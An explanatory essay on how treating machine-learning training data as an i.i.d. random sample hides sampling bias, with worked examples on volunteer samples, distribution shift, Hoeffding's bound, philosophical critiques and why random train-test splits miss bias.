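# How the assumption that training data are a random sample hides sampling bias in machine learning

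## What does it mean for training data to be a random sample?

A random sample is a set of cases chosen by chance from a larger population, where each member has a known probability of being chosen. Survey statisticians draw such samples so that a few thousand answers can represent a whole country. Much of the theory of machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to predict something, uses the same idea. Papers and textbooks usually treat the examples as random draws from the population in which the program will later run. But most datasets contain whatever was easy to collect, such as photographs from a web search or the records of one hospital.

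A developer normally divides the examples in two, fits the model to the *training set* and then tests it on the *test set*, which was not used in the fitting. *Accuracy* is the share of cases that the model gets right. A *confidence interval* allows for chance variation between samples by giving a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated random samples, usually 95%. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier with an accuracy of 93.5 ± 0.2%. By the textbook formula, a margin that small requires about 58,000 test images, and it is valid only if those images were picked at random.

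### Populations, frames and samples

The *target population* is all the cases to which a result or model should apply. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling*, a guide to survey design, describes the target population by the kind of unit, the place and the period. A *sampling frame* is the list or map used to reach those units, and it seldom matches the target population exactly. For example, a list of telephone numbers leaves out households without telephones. A survey aimed at all Canadians aged 15 and over might leave out people in the northern territories, on reserves and in institutions, as well as full-time members of the armed forces, who together make up about 2% of the target population. Its results would then apply only to the people it could reach.

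For an image classifier, Goldman and Tsotsos take the target population to be every image that anyone could pass to the model. If there are N of them, and pᵢ is 1 when the model gets image i right and 0 when it does not, the true accuracy is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N,

or a weighted version of the same average if some images turn up more often than others. Nobody can compute it. For photographs of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels they cite 10⁴⁰⁰ as a conservative lower bound on the number of possible images. No frame lists those, so nobody can draw lots from it.

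Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of the 100,000 adults on a town's register exercise every week, and the true figure is 40%. If the researcher draws 1,000 names by lottery and everybody answers, each adult has a 1% chance of selection, and the result will be within about 3 points of 40% in 95 out of 100 such draws. Now suppose the researcher puts up a notice instead and 1,000 people volunteer. People who exercise are keener to talk about it, so 1.5% of them volunteer, compared with 0.67% of everybody else. The sample then has 600 people who exercise and 400 who do not, and the same margin-of-error formula gives 60%, plus or minus 3 points. The volunteers are a *convenience sample*, meaning data that somebody collected because they were easy to get, with unknown selection probabilities.

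Unequal chances of selection are not a problem in themselves. Survey designers often oversample a small minority on purpose and then weight the answers to compensate, which they can do because they set the chances. The review *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* identifies the unknown selection process as the main problem with volunteer data. It adds that correcting the resulting bias requires information about the target population from outside the sample.

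In Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, six groups of about 5,000 US adults answered the same questionnaire in 2021. Three groups came from panels that recruit from randomly drawn home addresses, and three were online volunteers. Pew weighted all six in the same way and compared them with 28 benchmarks from government surveys and records. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the address-based panels and 5.8 for the volunteers. Pew traces much of the volunteers' error to "bogus respondents" who say Yes to almost anything, so selection does not explain the whole gap. The address-based panels also had a selection problem. All three overstated turnout at the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the volunteer samples came within a point. Pew knew each address's chance of selection, but not the chance that its residents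 would agree to join. *Are probability surveys bound to disappear for the production of official statistics?* cites several researchers who liken a random survey with a very low response rate to a survey of volunteers.

### Independent, identically distributed and exchangeable data

Machine learning papers rarely mention frames or lots. They usually describe the data as *i.i.d.*, short for independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that every data point comes from the same probability distribution. "Independent" means that no data point gives information about another. Repeated throws of one die are i.i.d., even if the die is loaded.

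*Exchangeable* is a weaker condition. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define data points Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if the joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Drawing without replacement, as from a register, satisfies this condition without satisfying independence. Take ten patients of whom three have an infection, and draw two:

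- The chance that the first has the infection is 3/10. The chance for the second is 2/9 if the first had it and 3/9 if not, so the first draw gives information about the second, and the draws are not independent.
- "Infected, then healthy" has probability 3/10 × 7/9 = 7/30. "Healthy, then infected" has probability 7/10 × 3/9, which is also 7/30. Order makes no difference, so the draws are exchangeable.
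- For someone who has not seen the first draw, the chance that the second patient has the infection is 3/10 × 2/9 + 7/10 × 3/9 = 3/10, the same as for the first. The draws are identically distributed.

The dependence between draws is visible with ten patients, but it hardly matters when 1,000 names are drawn from 100,000, so i.i.d. is a good approximation there. Still, Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, point out that data about people behave like draws without replacement, because the events in past records will not recur. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) accordingly treats exchangeability and i.i.d. as equivalent assumptions for infinite sequences but very different ones for finite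 sequences.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes two unrelated ways the i.i.d. assumption can fail. First, the training points may depend on one another, as twenty scans of the same patient do. The error on them may then approach the true error slowly or never. Second, new cases may come from a different distribution than the training data. In the book's example, a program predicts congestion on a network link, operators reroute traffic because of its predictions, and the past data then no longer describe the link.

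### Three things that people call random

In a typical machine learning project, "random" can refer to three things. The first is how cases entered the dataset. The second is the *random split*, in which a developer shuffles the finished dataset and divides it into a training part and a test part. The third is the *random seed*, a number that sets the starting point for the computer's pseudo-random numbers and so fixes such things as the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Only the first concerns how the dataset relates to the target population.

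*On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for how people enter a sample and how the sample is split. The p-design is the chance procedure that picks the sample from the population, and it must give every member a probability above zero of being picked. The q-design picks the training set from the sample. If both steps are simple random draws, the test cases are a random sample of everything the model has not yet seen, so errors on them give a fair estimate of errors in the rest of the population. Without a known p-design, the q-design relates the parts of the dataset only to each other. A researcher who splits the town's 1,000 volunteers at random into 800 and 200 will find about 60% exercisers in each part.

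People often call a sample representative without saying what it represents. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) quotes a description of splitting a dataset: "we expect that a representative sample will be in each subset". Each subset does represent the dataset, but not necessarily the population the data came from.

Seeds also affect results. *The FID Lottery* (2026) retrained an image generator many times and measured the spread in its FID, a score for how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones. The standard deviation was 0.44 when every seed varied, 0.34 when only the noise in the training procedure varied, 0.29 for initial weights alone and 0.22 for data order alone. In the language-model runs of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), initial weights and data order contributed about equally to the spread in the final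 loss. Repeating training with different seeds addresses this variation, and *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) repeated each training run with 100 seeds. But repeating training on data from the same 1,000 volunteers doesn't correct for how those volunteers differ from the wider population.

### How selection changes a distribution

Some notation makes the effect of entry exact. Let X stand for a case's *features*, the information the model receives, such as age and blood pressure or the pixels of a photograph. Let Y be the *label*, the thing to predict. Let the *selection indicator* S equal 1 for cases that entered the dataset and 0 for those that did not. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, use such a variable to connect the distribution in the target population with the one a learning algorithm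 receives. By Bayes' rule,

P(X, Y | S = 1) = P(X, Y) × P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1).

The left side is the distribution in the dataset, and P(X, Y) is the distribution in the population. The remaining ratio is the probability of including a case with those features and that label, divided by the average probability of inclusion. When the researcher selects people by a lottery with equal chances, the ratio is 1 for everyone and the two distributions are the same. For the volunteers who exercise, the ratio is 1.5% divided by 1%, or 1.5. Multiplying the true 40% by this ratio gives the 60% in the data.

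*Sampling bias* is systematic error that occurs when some members of the target population are more likely than others to enter the data. For example, a survey of teenage drug use conducted only in high schools has sampling bias because it misses everyone who dropped out. *Selection bias* is the broader term for error caused by any non-random filter, including a filter on labels. For example, a bank may have a file on every loan applicant but know about repayment only for the applicants it lent to. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

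*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which part of P(X, Y) changes.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of the features changes while the probability of a label given the features, P(Y | X), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons.

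In *label shift*, the frequency of the labels differs between two datasets, while cases with a given label look the same in both. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of an infection that causes the same symptoms in both datasets but may be much rarer in one. This difference alone is enough to make predictions less reliable. Suppose a test flags 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy ones. If half the people in a dataset are infected, 90% of those flagged are infected. If only 20 of 1,000 people are infected, the test flags 18 of them and 98 of the 980 healthy people, so only about 16% of those flagged are infected.

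In *concept shift*, or concept drift, P(Y | X) changes but the distribution of the features does not. The same paper's example is a newspaper article that counts as local news in one city and as world news in another.

Selection can produce covariate shift and label shift even when the world does not change. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) attributes covariate shift to sampling that depended on the features, and label shift to sampling that depended on the label. If selection depended on both together, the formula above implies that P(Y | X) in the dataset will generally differ from P(Y | X) in the population, so a model can learn a rule that is false outside the dataset. Shift can also arise with flawless selection if the world changes after the data are collected.

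### I.i.d. data from the wrong population

Whether data points are i.i.d. depends on how they relate to one another. This is separate from whether they represent a target population, which depends on how they relate to something outside the dataset. For example, a thousand throws of a loaded die are i.i.d., but they are a poor basis for predicting how other dice will land.

The town's volunteers can satisfy the i.i.d. assumption without representing the town. If each adult decides independently whether to come forward, the volunteers are effectively independent draws from a single distribution, in which 60% exercise. Every theorem that requires only i.i.d. data then applies to them. As the number of volunteers grows, their average converges, the confidence interval around 60% narrows, and a model's accuracy on held-out volunteers approaches its true accuracy among people who volunteer. The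 1,000 names drawn by lot do represent the town, even though they are slightly dependent on one another.

It is easy to overlook which population a sample represents. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays one hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample, provided X-rays there change little from year to year. But these X-rays are a random sample only of that hospital's X-rays. A company that wants to sell a model trained on them to other hospitals has a different target population and no sample from it.

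A dataset described as "representative" may not be a random sample, because the word has several meanings. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) finds three in use: every unit had a known chance of selection, every relevant subgroup appears in sufficient numbers, or the sample suits the question being asked. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, use US Census data to show that covering the full range of inputs and matching the target population are competing aims. For example, a dataset with equal numbers from a small group and a large one covers the small group well but misstates its share of the population. Even a perfect sample of one population provides no margin of error for performance in another, because the sampling theory behind the confidence interval covers only the population sampled. *Predictive Representativity* goes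 further and holds that such a sample "says nothing about performance" in the other population, which is too strong if taken literally, since two neighbouring towns have a lot in common.

An author can write "i.i.d." without naming any population. Höltgen and Williamson observe that people also usually discuss how well a model "generalises" without saying to whom.

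## Why is the assumption made, and is it a harmless simplification?

Developers cannot test a model on every case it will be used on, but under the i.i.d. assumption they can test it on a few thousand and estimate, within a margin of error, how it will do on the rest. In *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, Derr and Williamson (2025) list results that rest on the assumption, including the law of large numbers (averages settle down as data accumulate), the central limit theorem (the source of the bell curve behind most confidence intervals) and the guarantees of learning theory. The assumption also makes computation easier, because the probability of a dataset becomes the product of the probabilities of its cases. Derr and Williamson quote a textbook that uses one sentence to adopt the assumption for the whole book.

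### What the assumption makes possible

A simple example is *Hoeffding's inequality*, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It applies here to a fixed model, meaning one that the developer finished before looking at the test cases. Let Zᵢ equal 1 if the model gets test case i right and 0 if it does not. The measured accuracy â is the average of Z₁, …, Zₙ, and the true accuracy a is the probability that the model gets a new case right. If the n test cases are i.i.d. draws from the same distribution as the new cases, then for any margin ε

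P(|â − a| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test cases, ε = √(3.689 / 20,000) = 0.0136, so measured and true accuracy differ by at most 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence.

The formula does not depend on the size of the population or the design of the model, so the same 10,000 images would do for a population of a million images or of 10⁴⁰⁰. The result also applies when a developer chooses among many models. If a million candidates are compared on the same 10,000 images, the margin that covers all of them widens only to 3.0 points once their separate chances of a misleading result are added up. Much of learning theory refines this calculation to cover models that a computer fits to the data.

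The proof is short, and it shows where the assumption enters:

1. Let D be the sum of the n differences Zᵢ − a. For any positive number s, Markov's inequality gives P(D ≥ nε) ≤ exp(−snε) × E[exp(sD)], where E stands for the expected value.
2. The term exp(sD) is a product of n factors, one for each test case. Because the cases are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the n expected values.
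3. Each Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and has mean a, so each of those expected values is at most exp(s²/8).
4. The bound is now exp(−snε + ns²/8). It is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Errors in the other direction have the same bound, hence the factor of 2.

Step 2 fails when the cases depend on one another. Suppose the 10,000 test cases are scans of 500 patients, 20 scans each, and the model gets each patient's scans either all right or all wrong. The test then contains only 500 independent results, and the margin is 6.1 points instead of 1.4.

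Step 3 fails when the cases come from the wrong population. Suppose a program recognises animals in 95% of photographs taken by day and 75% of those taken at night. Its users will take half their pictures at night, so its true accuracy is 85%. The developer tests it on pictures from a website where 90% were taken by day. Each Zᵢ now has mean 93%, and the rest of the proof still holds with 93% in place of a. With 10,000 pictures, the developer will very probably measure an accuracy between 91.6% and 94.4%, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the error.

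### Clean data and random data

Most authors state the assumption without defending it. *Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026), on the theory of neural networks, does defend it. It calls it reasonable to assume that all data points are i.i.d. according to a distribution p(x, y), and gives an example of how each half of the assumption could be violated. In a dataset for telling cats from dogs, a few images of toads would come from a different distribution, while repeated samples would violate independence. It concludes that both assumptions "simply correspond to working with a cleaned and well curated data-set", and adds that practitioners spend much of their time on such curation.

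*Sanitising* is a fair word for this move, because it turns an assumption about data collection into a description of how tidy the data are. Suppose we take cat and dog photographs that pet owners posted online and delete every picture of a toad and every duplicate. The remaining photographs are still ones that pet owners chose to post, and probably few of them show strays or are blurred. Cleaning can remove cases that entered the dataset (S = 1 in the notation used earlier), but it can't add cases that didn't (S = 0).

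The two violations are also less clear than they look. If toads turn up at a steady rate throughout the collection, the images can still be i.i.d. draws from a distribution over three kinds of animal. The toads are a fault because the target population is cats and dogs. Duplicates are a fault if a copying error produced them, but some repeats are genuine. If 400 of 1,000 messages to a help desk contain the same question about passwords and the rest are all different, removing duplicates leaves that question in only one of 601 messages. This introduces a sampling bias, and accuracy on the file will barely reflect performance on 40% of the messages the desk receives.

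Helias and colleagues can make the assumption without harm for their purpose. They say at the outset that their notes do not cover shifts between training and test distributions, and a theory of learning from a distribution has to start from some distribution. The assumption does harm when a reader takes the tidiness of a real dataset as evidence that it holds there. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016), a guide to common misreadings of statistics, describes assumptions of random sampling as "deceptively simple to write down mathematically" and hard to satisfy or verify. In a study of people, they can depend on a long series of steps, such as finding the subjects, getting their consent and keeping track of them afterwards, and most of these steps happen before anyone cleans the data.

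### Assumptions as claims about the world

Statisticians argued about this assumption long before machine learning used it as widely as it does now. *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence* recounts that Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, held that the choice of a statistical model should answer the question "Of what population is this a random sample?" Fisher thought that a researcher could test afterwards whether the answer was adequate.

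Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, looked at how researchers in criminal justice answer that question for convenience samples. Their thesis is that anyone who applies the standard formulas to such data makes a claim about how the social world produced them, usually without noticing. Suppose a researcher has interviewed the women now living in one shelter for victims of domestic violence and wants to know how many would like a restraining order. Berk and Freedman consider three ways to treat the data:

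- **As the whole population.** The result then describes these women and nobody else. That is enough for planning services for them, and no margin of error is necessary.
- **As a random sample from a real population,** such as everyone who stayed in the area's shelters over the past year. This requires constant chances of selection and independence from one admission to the next. But family violence has seasons, with Christmas a particularly bad time, and some shelters are less likely than others to admit women with children. Staff who have had difficulties with one resident may also turn away similar women later, so admissions depend on one another.
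- **As a random sample from an imaginary population,** such as all the residents whom the same social processes could have produced. No amount of money would allow a researcher to study that population. Its definition is circular, since it is whatever population would make the data a random sample.

Berk and Freedman write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". The unknown distribution in a machine learning paper is often an imaginary population. An author who describes p(x, y) only by saying that the data are i.i.d. draws from it has defined p as whatever distribution the data are a random sample of.

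They also simulated cases that were modestly dependent on one another. A probation officer decides whether to cite offenders for breaking the terms of their probation. The chance of a citation is 50% if the officer cited the previous offender and 10% otherwise. For 100 cases with 17 citations, the usual formula gives a *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, of 3.8 percentage points. The correct figure is 5.8, about 50% larger. In a second version, the officer bases each decision on whichever of the previous four cases is most similar. The standard error rises to 6.2 points, although the correlation between one case and the next is only about 0.12, too weak for most analysts to notice.

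An error of this size can change a conclusion. In another of their examples, black people make up 34% of those on probation in a district but 45% of the 119 whom officers cite. The usual test compares this 11-point gap with a standard error of 4.6 points and finds it statistically significant. The test assumes that officers who ignored race would cite people at random. If dependence between the citations made the true standard error 50% larger, the gap would be only about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 2, and the test could not show bias, though the officers might still be biased.

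In *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020) mostly agree with Berk and Freedman's argument. A standard error measures how much results would vary over repeated random samples. They argue that if nobody drew a random sample, there is no such variation to measure, unless the researcher can correct for the selection. But they accept some imaginary populations. For example, data on education and birth rates in all the member states of the United Nations already cover the whole population. A researcher may still treat them as one outcome of a stable system that will continue to operate, provided the researcher specifies the period over which it is stable. A survey of the 100 students who happen to be in a classroom on a Monday morning does not justify a similar generalization, because an imagined random process behind their answers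 would concern only those 100 students.

Researchers can state their sampling assumption even when they do not draw a random sample. *Readability of U.S. food handler training materials* (2026) analyses 14 study guides found by a systematic search. The paper acknowledges that the guides are not a probability sample and treats them instead as products of a drafting process in US public health agencies. It also states the assumption this requires, that the 14 do not differ systematically from other guides produced by the same process. Berk and Freedman would probably still call the population of such guides imaginary, but because the assumption is stated, a reader who knows of an unusual agency can identify which assumption it contradicts.

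### Critics within machine learning

*The Rhetoric of Machine Learning* (Williamson, 2024), a talk by the learning theorist Robert Williamson, describes the typical machine learning paper as an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise. The premise is that the data are independent draws from some probability distribution (iid). Williamson said that much of the data is really a convenience sample of whatever was lying around, but that with the "simple incantation" of "drawn iid", researchers can get on with their models without worrying about the chain of events that created the data.

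Williamson was giving a talk, and he notes that he would hedge more in a purely written work. He doesn't count how many papers make the move. The lecture notes of Helias and colleagues fit his description, but one example can't show how common it is. His more specific point is easier to check. He observes that statistics texts define independence and random variables but give no complete mathematical account of how one "draws" a sample from a distribution. Derr and Williamson add that the nearest thing to an account is the indirect claim that the world produces data in such a way that the law of large numbers holds. That claim does little to justify using the law, because it assumes that the law holds.

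#### Finite populations

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, go further and deny that a true distribution exists, at least where the data concern people. If it were defined as the frequencies in some complete population, such as everyone in the United Kingdom over the next ten years, it would change if the period were twenty years, because few people share any detailed combination of attributes. They also give the example of a loan applicant with a very high income and an otherwise excellent record. If only three such people exist among millions and two of them happen to default, the "true" probability of default for this profile is 2/3. No sensible lender would want a model to learn that figure, because lenders want general patterns that predict well on average.

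They propose to do without the distribution and reason about a finite set of cases, some of which the model trains on and some of which it does not. Their main theorem adapts a result by Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory. Take l + k cases, and consider every possible way of picking l of them as a training set. Let h be the *VC dimension* of the class of models, which is the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, it is 3. If k ≥ l > 2/ε, then the share of possible training sets for which any model in the class has error rates more than ε apart on the training set and on the remaining k cases is less than

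9 × (2l)ʰ / h! × exp(−ε²l / 4).

With 20,000 training cases, at least as many remaining ones, straight-line models and a margin of 10 points, this comes to fewer than 2 in 100 million. So the familiar guarantee still holds without any data-generating distribution. It is now a count of possible training sets, and Höltgen and Williamson note that it becomes a probability only if one assumes every possible draw is equally likely.

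They see the practical advantage as being able to write down which members of the population entered the dataset. They can then use the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's formula, which links the error of an estimate to the correlation between being in the dataset and the quantity of interest. In the usual framework, a researcher who wants to model sampling bias has to introduce a second, "corrupted" distribution, which, like the first, nobody can examine directly.

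#### Randomness relative to a rule

Derr and Williamson object to the idea that data are simply random or not. In standard probability theory, two events are independent if the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities. Their example is one throw of a die, where A is "one or two" and B is "two or three". With a fair die, the probability of both is 1/6 and the product is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so A and B are not independent. With a die that shows only two and three, each half the time, the probability of both is 1/2 and the product is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, so they are independent. Whether the same two events are independent therefore depends entirely on the probabilities, and the mathematics doesn't specify what those probabilities mean in the world.

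They turn to Richard von Mises, who built his theory of probability on sequences of observations. In that theory, a *selection rule* picks out part of a sequence without using the outcomes of the observations it selects. The sequence is random relative to the rule if an outcome is as frequent in the selected part as in the whole. Suppose that in a long list of hospital patients, an infection is as common among every tenth patient as among all of them, but more common among those who arrived at a weekend. The list is then random relative to selecting every tenth patient, but not relative to selecting weekend admissions.

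No useful sequence could be random relative to every possible rule, because one of those rules would pick exactly the infected patients. Somebody therefore has to choose which rules matter. Derr and Williamson compare this to choosing which groups a model should be fair to, since several common definitions of fairness also require statistical independence, for example between a model's predictions and a person's group. They argue that neither choice has a universally right answer. Von Mises' idea, read a little loosely, also describes sampling bias. In the earlier example, the residents on the town register are not random relative to the rule "answered the notice", because exercise is more common among those who answered than on the register as a whole.

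#### The charge of circularity

Kim and Kang (2026) make the most radical criticism in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, which challenges *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *learning*. Leslie Valiant introduced this theory in 1984, and it gives guarantees of the same general kind as Hoeffding's inequality. Kim and Kang consider a machine that tries to learn a true probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow. The theory's guarantee concerns how often the machine is wrong, and counting its mistakes requires knowing whether each day's forecast equalled the true probability. Observing the weather doesn't reveal this, since rain is compatible with a true probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The i.i.d. assumption avoids this problem by stipulating that all the days in the sample share a single probability. Kim and Kang call this reasoning circular because sorting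 days by their probability is what the machine was supposed to learn.

The circularity argument applies only when the thing to be learned is itself a probability. It does not affect the earlier Hoeffding example, because anyone can see whether a program has mistaken a cat for a dog. Even for the weather, "circular" seems too strong. Someone who assumes that every day has the same chance of rain must still estimate that chance from the record of wet and dry days. But the assumption is still a strong premise about the world, and no finite record can prove it.

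Kim and Kang propose a demanding remedy, under which a machine has learned a probability only if it can prove, from its records and without any general assumption about the data, that its estimates will converge on the truth. Their example of success is the probability of a sentence in an "ideal corpus" of everything that people have said or written up to some date. This corpus contains the entire population, so nothing has to be inferred from a sample. They also accept that PAC learning is highly valuable in practice for working out how much data a given accuracy requires.

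### The case for an idealisation

Some critics accept that this simplification often works. Höltgen and Williamson call data-generating distributions a useful idealisation for gambling devices and for the pseudo-random numbers that computers produce, and they don't want to abolish the framework. They also argue that the assumption matters less in training than in evaluation. Deep learning does not depend on any particular formal theory, and developers choose training methods because the resulting models score well. The assumption matters more when somebody uses a score on existing data to predict performance on future cases.

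Medical researchers who combine several trials of a treatment often assume that the effects in those trials are i.i.d. draws from a wider population of similar effects. Berk and Freedman criticize this practice and ask which potential studies that population contains. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* concedes that no such population exists but considers the idea useful because it lets conclusions extend beyond the trials at hand. Doctors do need conclusions that apply to patients outside the trials, but that need is not evidence that the existing trials resemble a random sample.

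A more principled defence goes back to de Finetti, for whom probabilities were degrees of belief. On this view exchangeability is a judgement that a person makes about some observations, and his theorem about mixtures of i.i.d. sequences describes how that person must then reason. For observations with two possible values, *Statistical inference with exchangeability and martingales* gives the person's probabilities as

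p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ) Π(dθ).

The person reasons as if there were an unknown frequency θ, with the observations independent once θ is known, and Π describes the person's initial opinion about θ. No true distribution has to exist. Someone who initially considers every value of θ equally likely, then learns that 600 of 1,000 people exercise, will put the chance that the next person does at 601/1,002, or about 60%.

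This answers the complaint that the distribution is a fiction, but it does not help with sampling bias. The calculation is reasonable if the next person is another volunteer, but if the next person comes from the town register, it requires judging that volunteers and non-volunteers are interchangeable. Nobody who knows about the notice should make that judgement. *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* points out that different observers may disagree about whether variables are exchangeable. *From exchangeability to rational belief* (2025) defends exchangeability as a rational default where temporal or causal structure is absent. A notice that attracts people who exercise is a causal structure, though an analyst who receives only the finished file may never learn of the notice.

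### Does a sample need to be random at all?

Some philosophers deny that inference from a sample requires random selection. *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (Campbell and Franklin, 2004) defends an argument that Donald Williams published in 1947 and David Stove later developed. Williams's argument is a reply to David Hume, who held that any argument for induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, must assume its own conclusion.

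Suppose a barrel holds 100,000 balls, one third of them blue, one third yellow and one third black. The great majority of the possible sets of 1,000 balls have roughly the same mix of colours as the barrel. For blue alone, about 96% of the sets come within 3 percentage points of a third. This follows from arithmetic, and something similar holds for a barrel with any other mix. So someone who has 1,000 balls from a barrel of unknown mix, and no reason to think them untypical, should believe that their mix is probably close to the barrel's.

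Critics had objected that this works only for balls picked at random. Marcus Giaquinto imagined that most ravens are not black, but that the non-black ones live in remote places where nobody sees them. Campbell and Franklin reply that this is a bare possibility, and that bare possibilities are why induction gives probability and not certainty. Their example is a dog that fetches one ball from a barrel in which 99 of 100 are red. If we know that its trainer taught it to avoid red balls, we should not expect a red one, but if we have no reason to suspect such training, we should expect one without first having to prove that the dog is impartial.

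Campbell and Franklin also compare two inferences. Someone who trusts a random sample reasons that most large samples chosen by a random method match the population, that this is such a sample, and that it therefore probably matches. Campbell and Franklin leave out the random method and reason that most large samples match the population, that this is a large sample, and that it therefore probably matches. They see no reason to accept the first inference and reject the second.

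The town's volunteers provide a test because their selection process is known. The register lists 100,000 people, 40% of whom exercise. By Hoeffding's inequality, which also covers draws without replacement, fewer than one in 10¹⁹ of the possible groups of 1,000 contain 55% or more who exercise. The notice produces such a group more than 99 times in 100, so the calculation about possible groups, though correct, is useless as a guide to the group that volunteered.

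Höltgen and Williamson's theorem has the same limit. Suppose there are 40,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and a linear model trained on all the patients from the first hospital gets 5% of them wrong and 30% of the patients from the second. By the theorem, fewer than 2 in 100 million possible training sets produce a gap above 10 percentage points, and this training set is one of them. It was used because only the first hospital shared its records, and the rarity of such training sets among all the possible ones doesn't make that less likely.

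Campbell and Franklin would not dispute either verdict. They say their argument no longer applies once we have a reason to think the sample is unrepresentative, and that the reason "need not be anything very definite". We learn little about the species from a thousand orange birds if all birds in that valley are orange. But this concession also answers the argument from parity. If the names were picked by lottery, learning more about how they were picked gives us no reason to change our minds, unless we learn something about the people picked. Without a lottery, one remark from whoever put up the notice can overturn the conclusion. The two inferences may be equally good for someone who knows nothing else, but usually only the one from a random sample will still hold once we learn more about how the sample was collected.

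That matters for machine learning because an analyst can remain ignorant of where a dataset came from simply by not asking. Campbell and Franklin's examples suggest that the analyst shouldn't trust the data merely for lack of a specific reason to suspect it, though a careless reader could take them to say otherwise. They see no need to collect specimens from all over the world to measure the specific gravity of a new substance, because experience shows that the laws of physics don't vary from place to place. But they recommend deliberately sampling different kinds of people to study political opinions, because experience shows that opinions do vary, and they extend this to opinions about music even for a researcher who knows nothing about musical taste. By that standard, what is generally known about hospitals and websites is already a reason to ask how a dataset of patients or photographs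 was assembled.

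## Why does a random train-test split hide sampling bias?

A random split gives the training and test sets nearly the same mix of cases. If one kind of case is too common in the full dataset, it will usually be too common in the test set as well, so the test score measures performance on data with the same bias.

Suppose two hospitals, A and B, will use a model that reads chest scans. Hospital A will supply 20% of the scans it reads, and B will supply 80%. But 80% of the scans in the dataset come from A and 20% from B, because A digitised its archive earlier. The model is right on 95% of scans from A and 70% of scans from B.

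The developer holds out 10,000 scans at random. About 8,000 of them come from A, and chance will rarely move that number by more than 80. The expected test accuracy is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%,

with a margin of error of 0.6 points. In the target population, the accuracy is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%.

The test result is off by 15 points, which is 25 times its stated margin of error. Reshuffling the data with a new seed still gives about 90%. So does *cross-validation*, in which the developer splits the data into, say, ten parts called folds and tests on each one after training on the other nine.

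In the notation used earlier, every case in the dataset has S = 1. The shuffle ignores features and labels, so the training and test parts both follow P(X, Y | S = 1), and comparing them gives no information about cases with S = 0. If each record names its hospital, the developer can score the model separately on each hospital's scans, find the 95% and 70% scores, and reweight them. But the weights, 20% and 80%, are not in the dataset, and a third hospital that sent no scans would have no score to reweight.

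Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for the Australian defence department, describes a model that predicts income and is built from data on men only. Its test score may be accurate for men, but it is a poor guide to the model's performance on women unless the two groups are similar. Keevers considers cross-validation nearly worthless without background information when a person's chance of being in the data also depends on income itself. Filtering the data can also make a test easier without removing an obvious group. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases. Those are often the hardest to diagnose, so no random split of the remaining cases could show how well the model would diagnose them.

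### Near-copies in the test set

Developers hold out test cases mainly to catch a model that has memorised its training data, since memorised answers don't help with new cases. This check fails when the test set contains near-copies of training cases, because dependence between the two sets raises the model's score. Dependence among the test cases themselves, as with twenty scans of one patient, widens the true margin of error.

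Kapoor and Narayanan class this as a form of *leakage*, which they define as a spurious link between features and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. One of their examples is a study that predicted gene mutations from images of tissue and had images of the same patients in both the training and test sets. A model can do well on such a test by recognising a patient's tissue and repeating that patient's result, but this doesn't work for a new patient. The overlap is a fault only because the study made a claim about new patients. New scans of the same people are a fair test of a program that will only monitor the people it was trained on.

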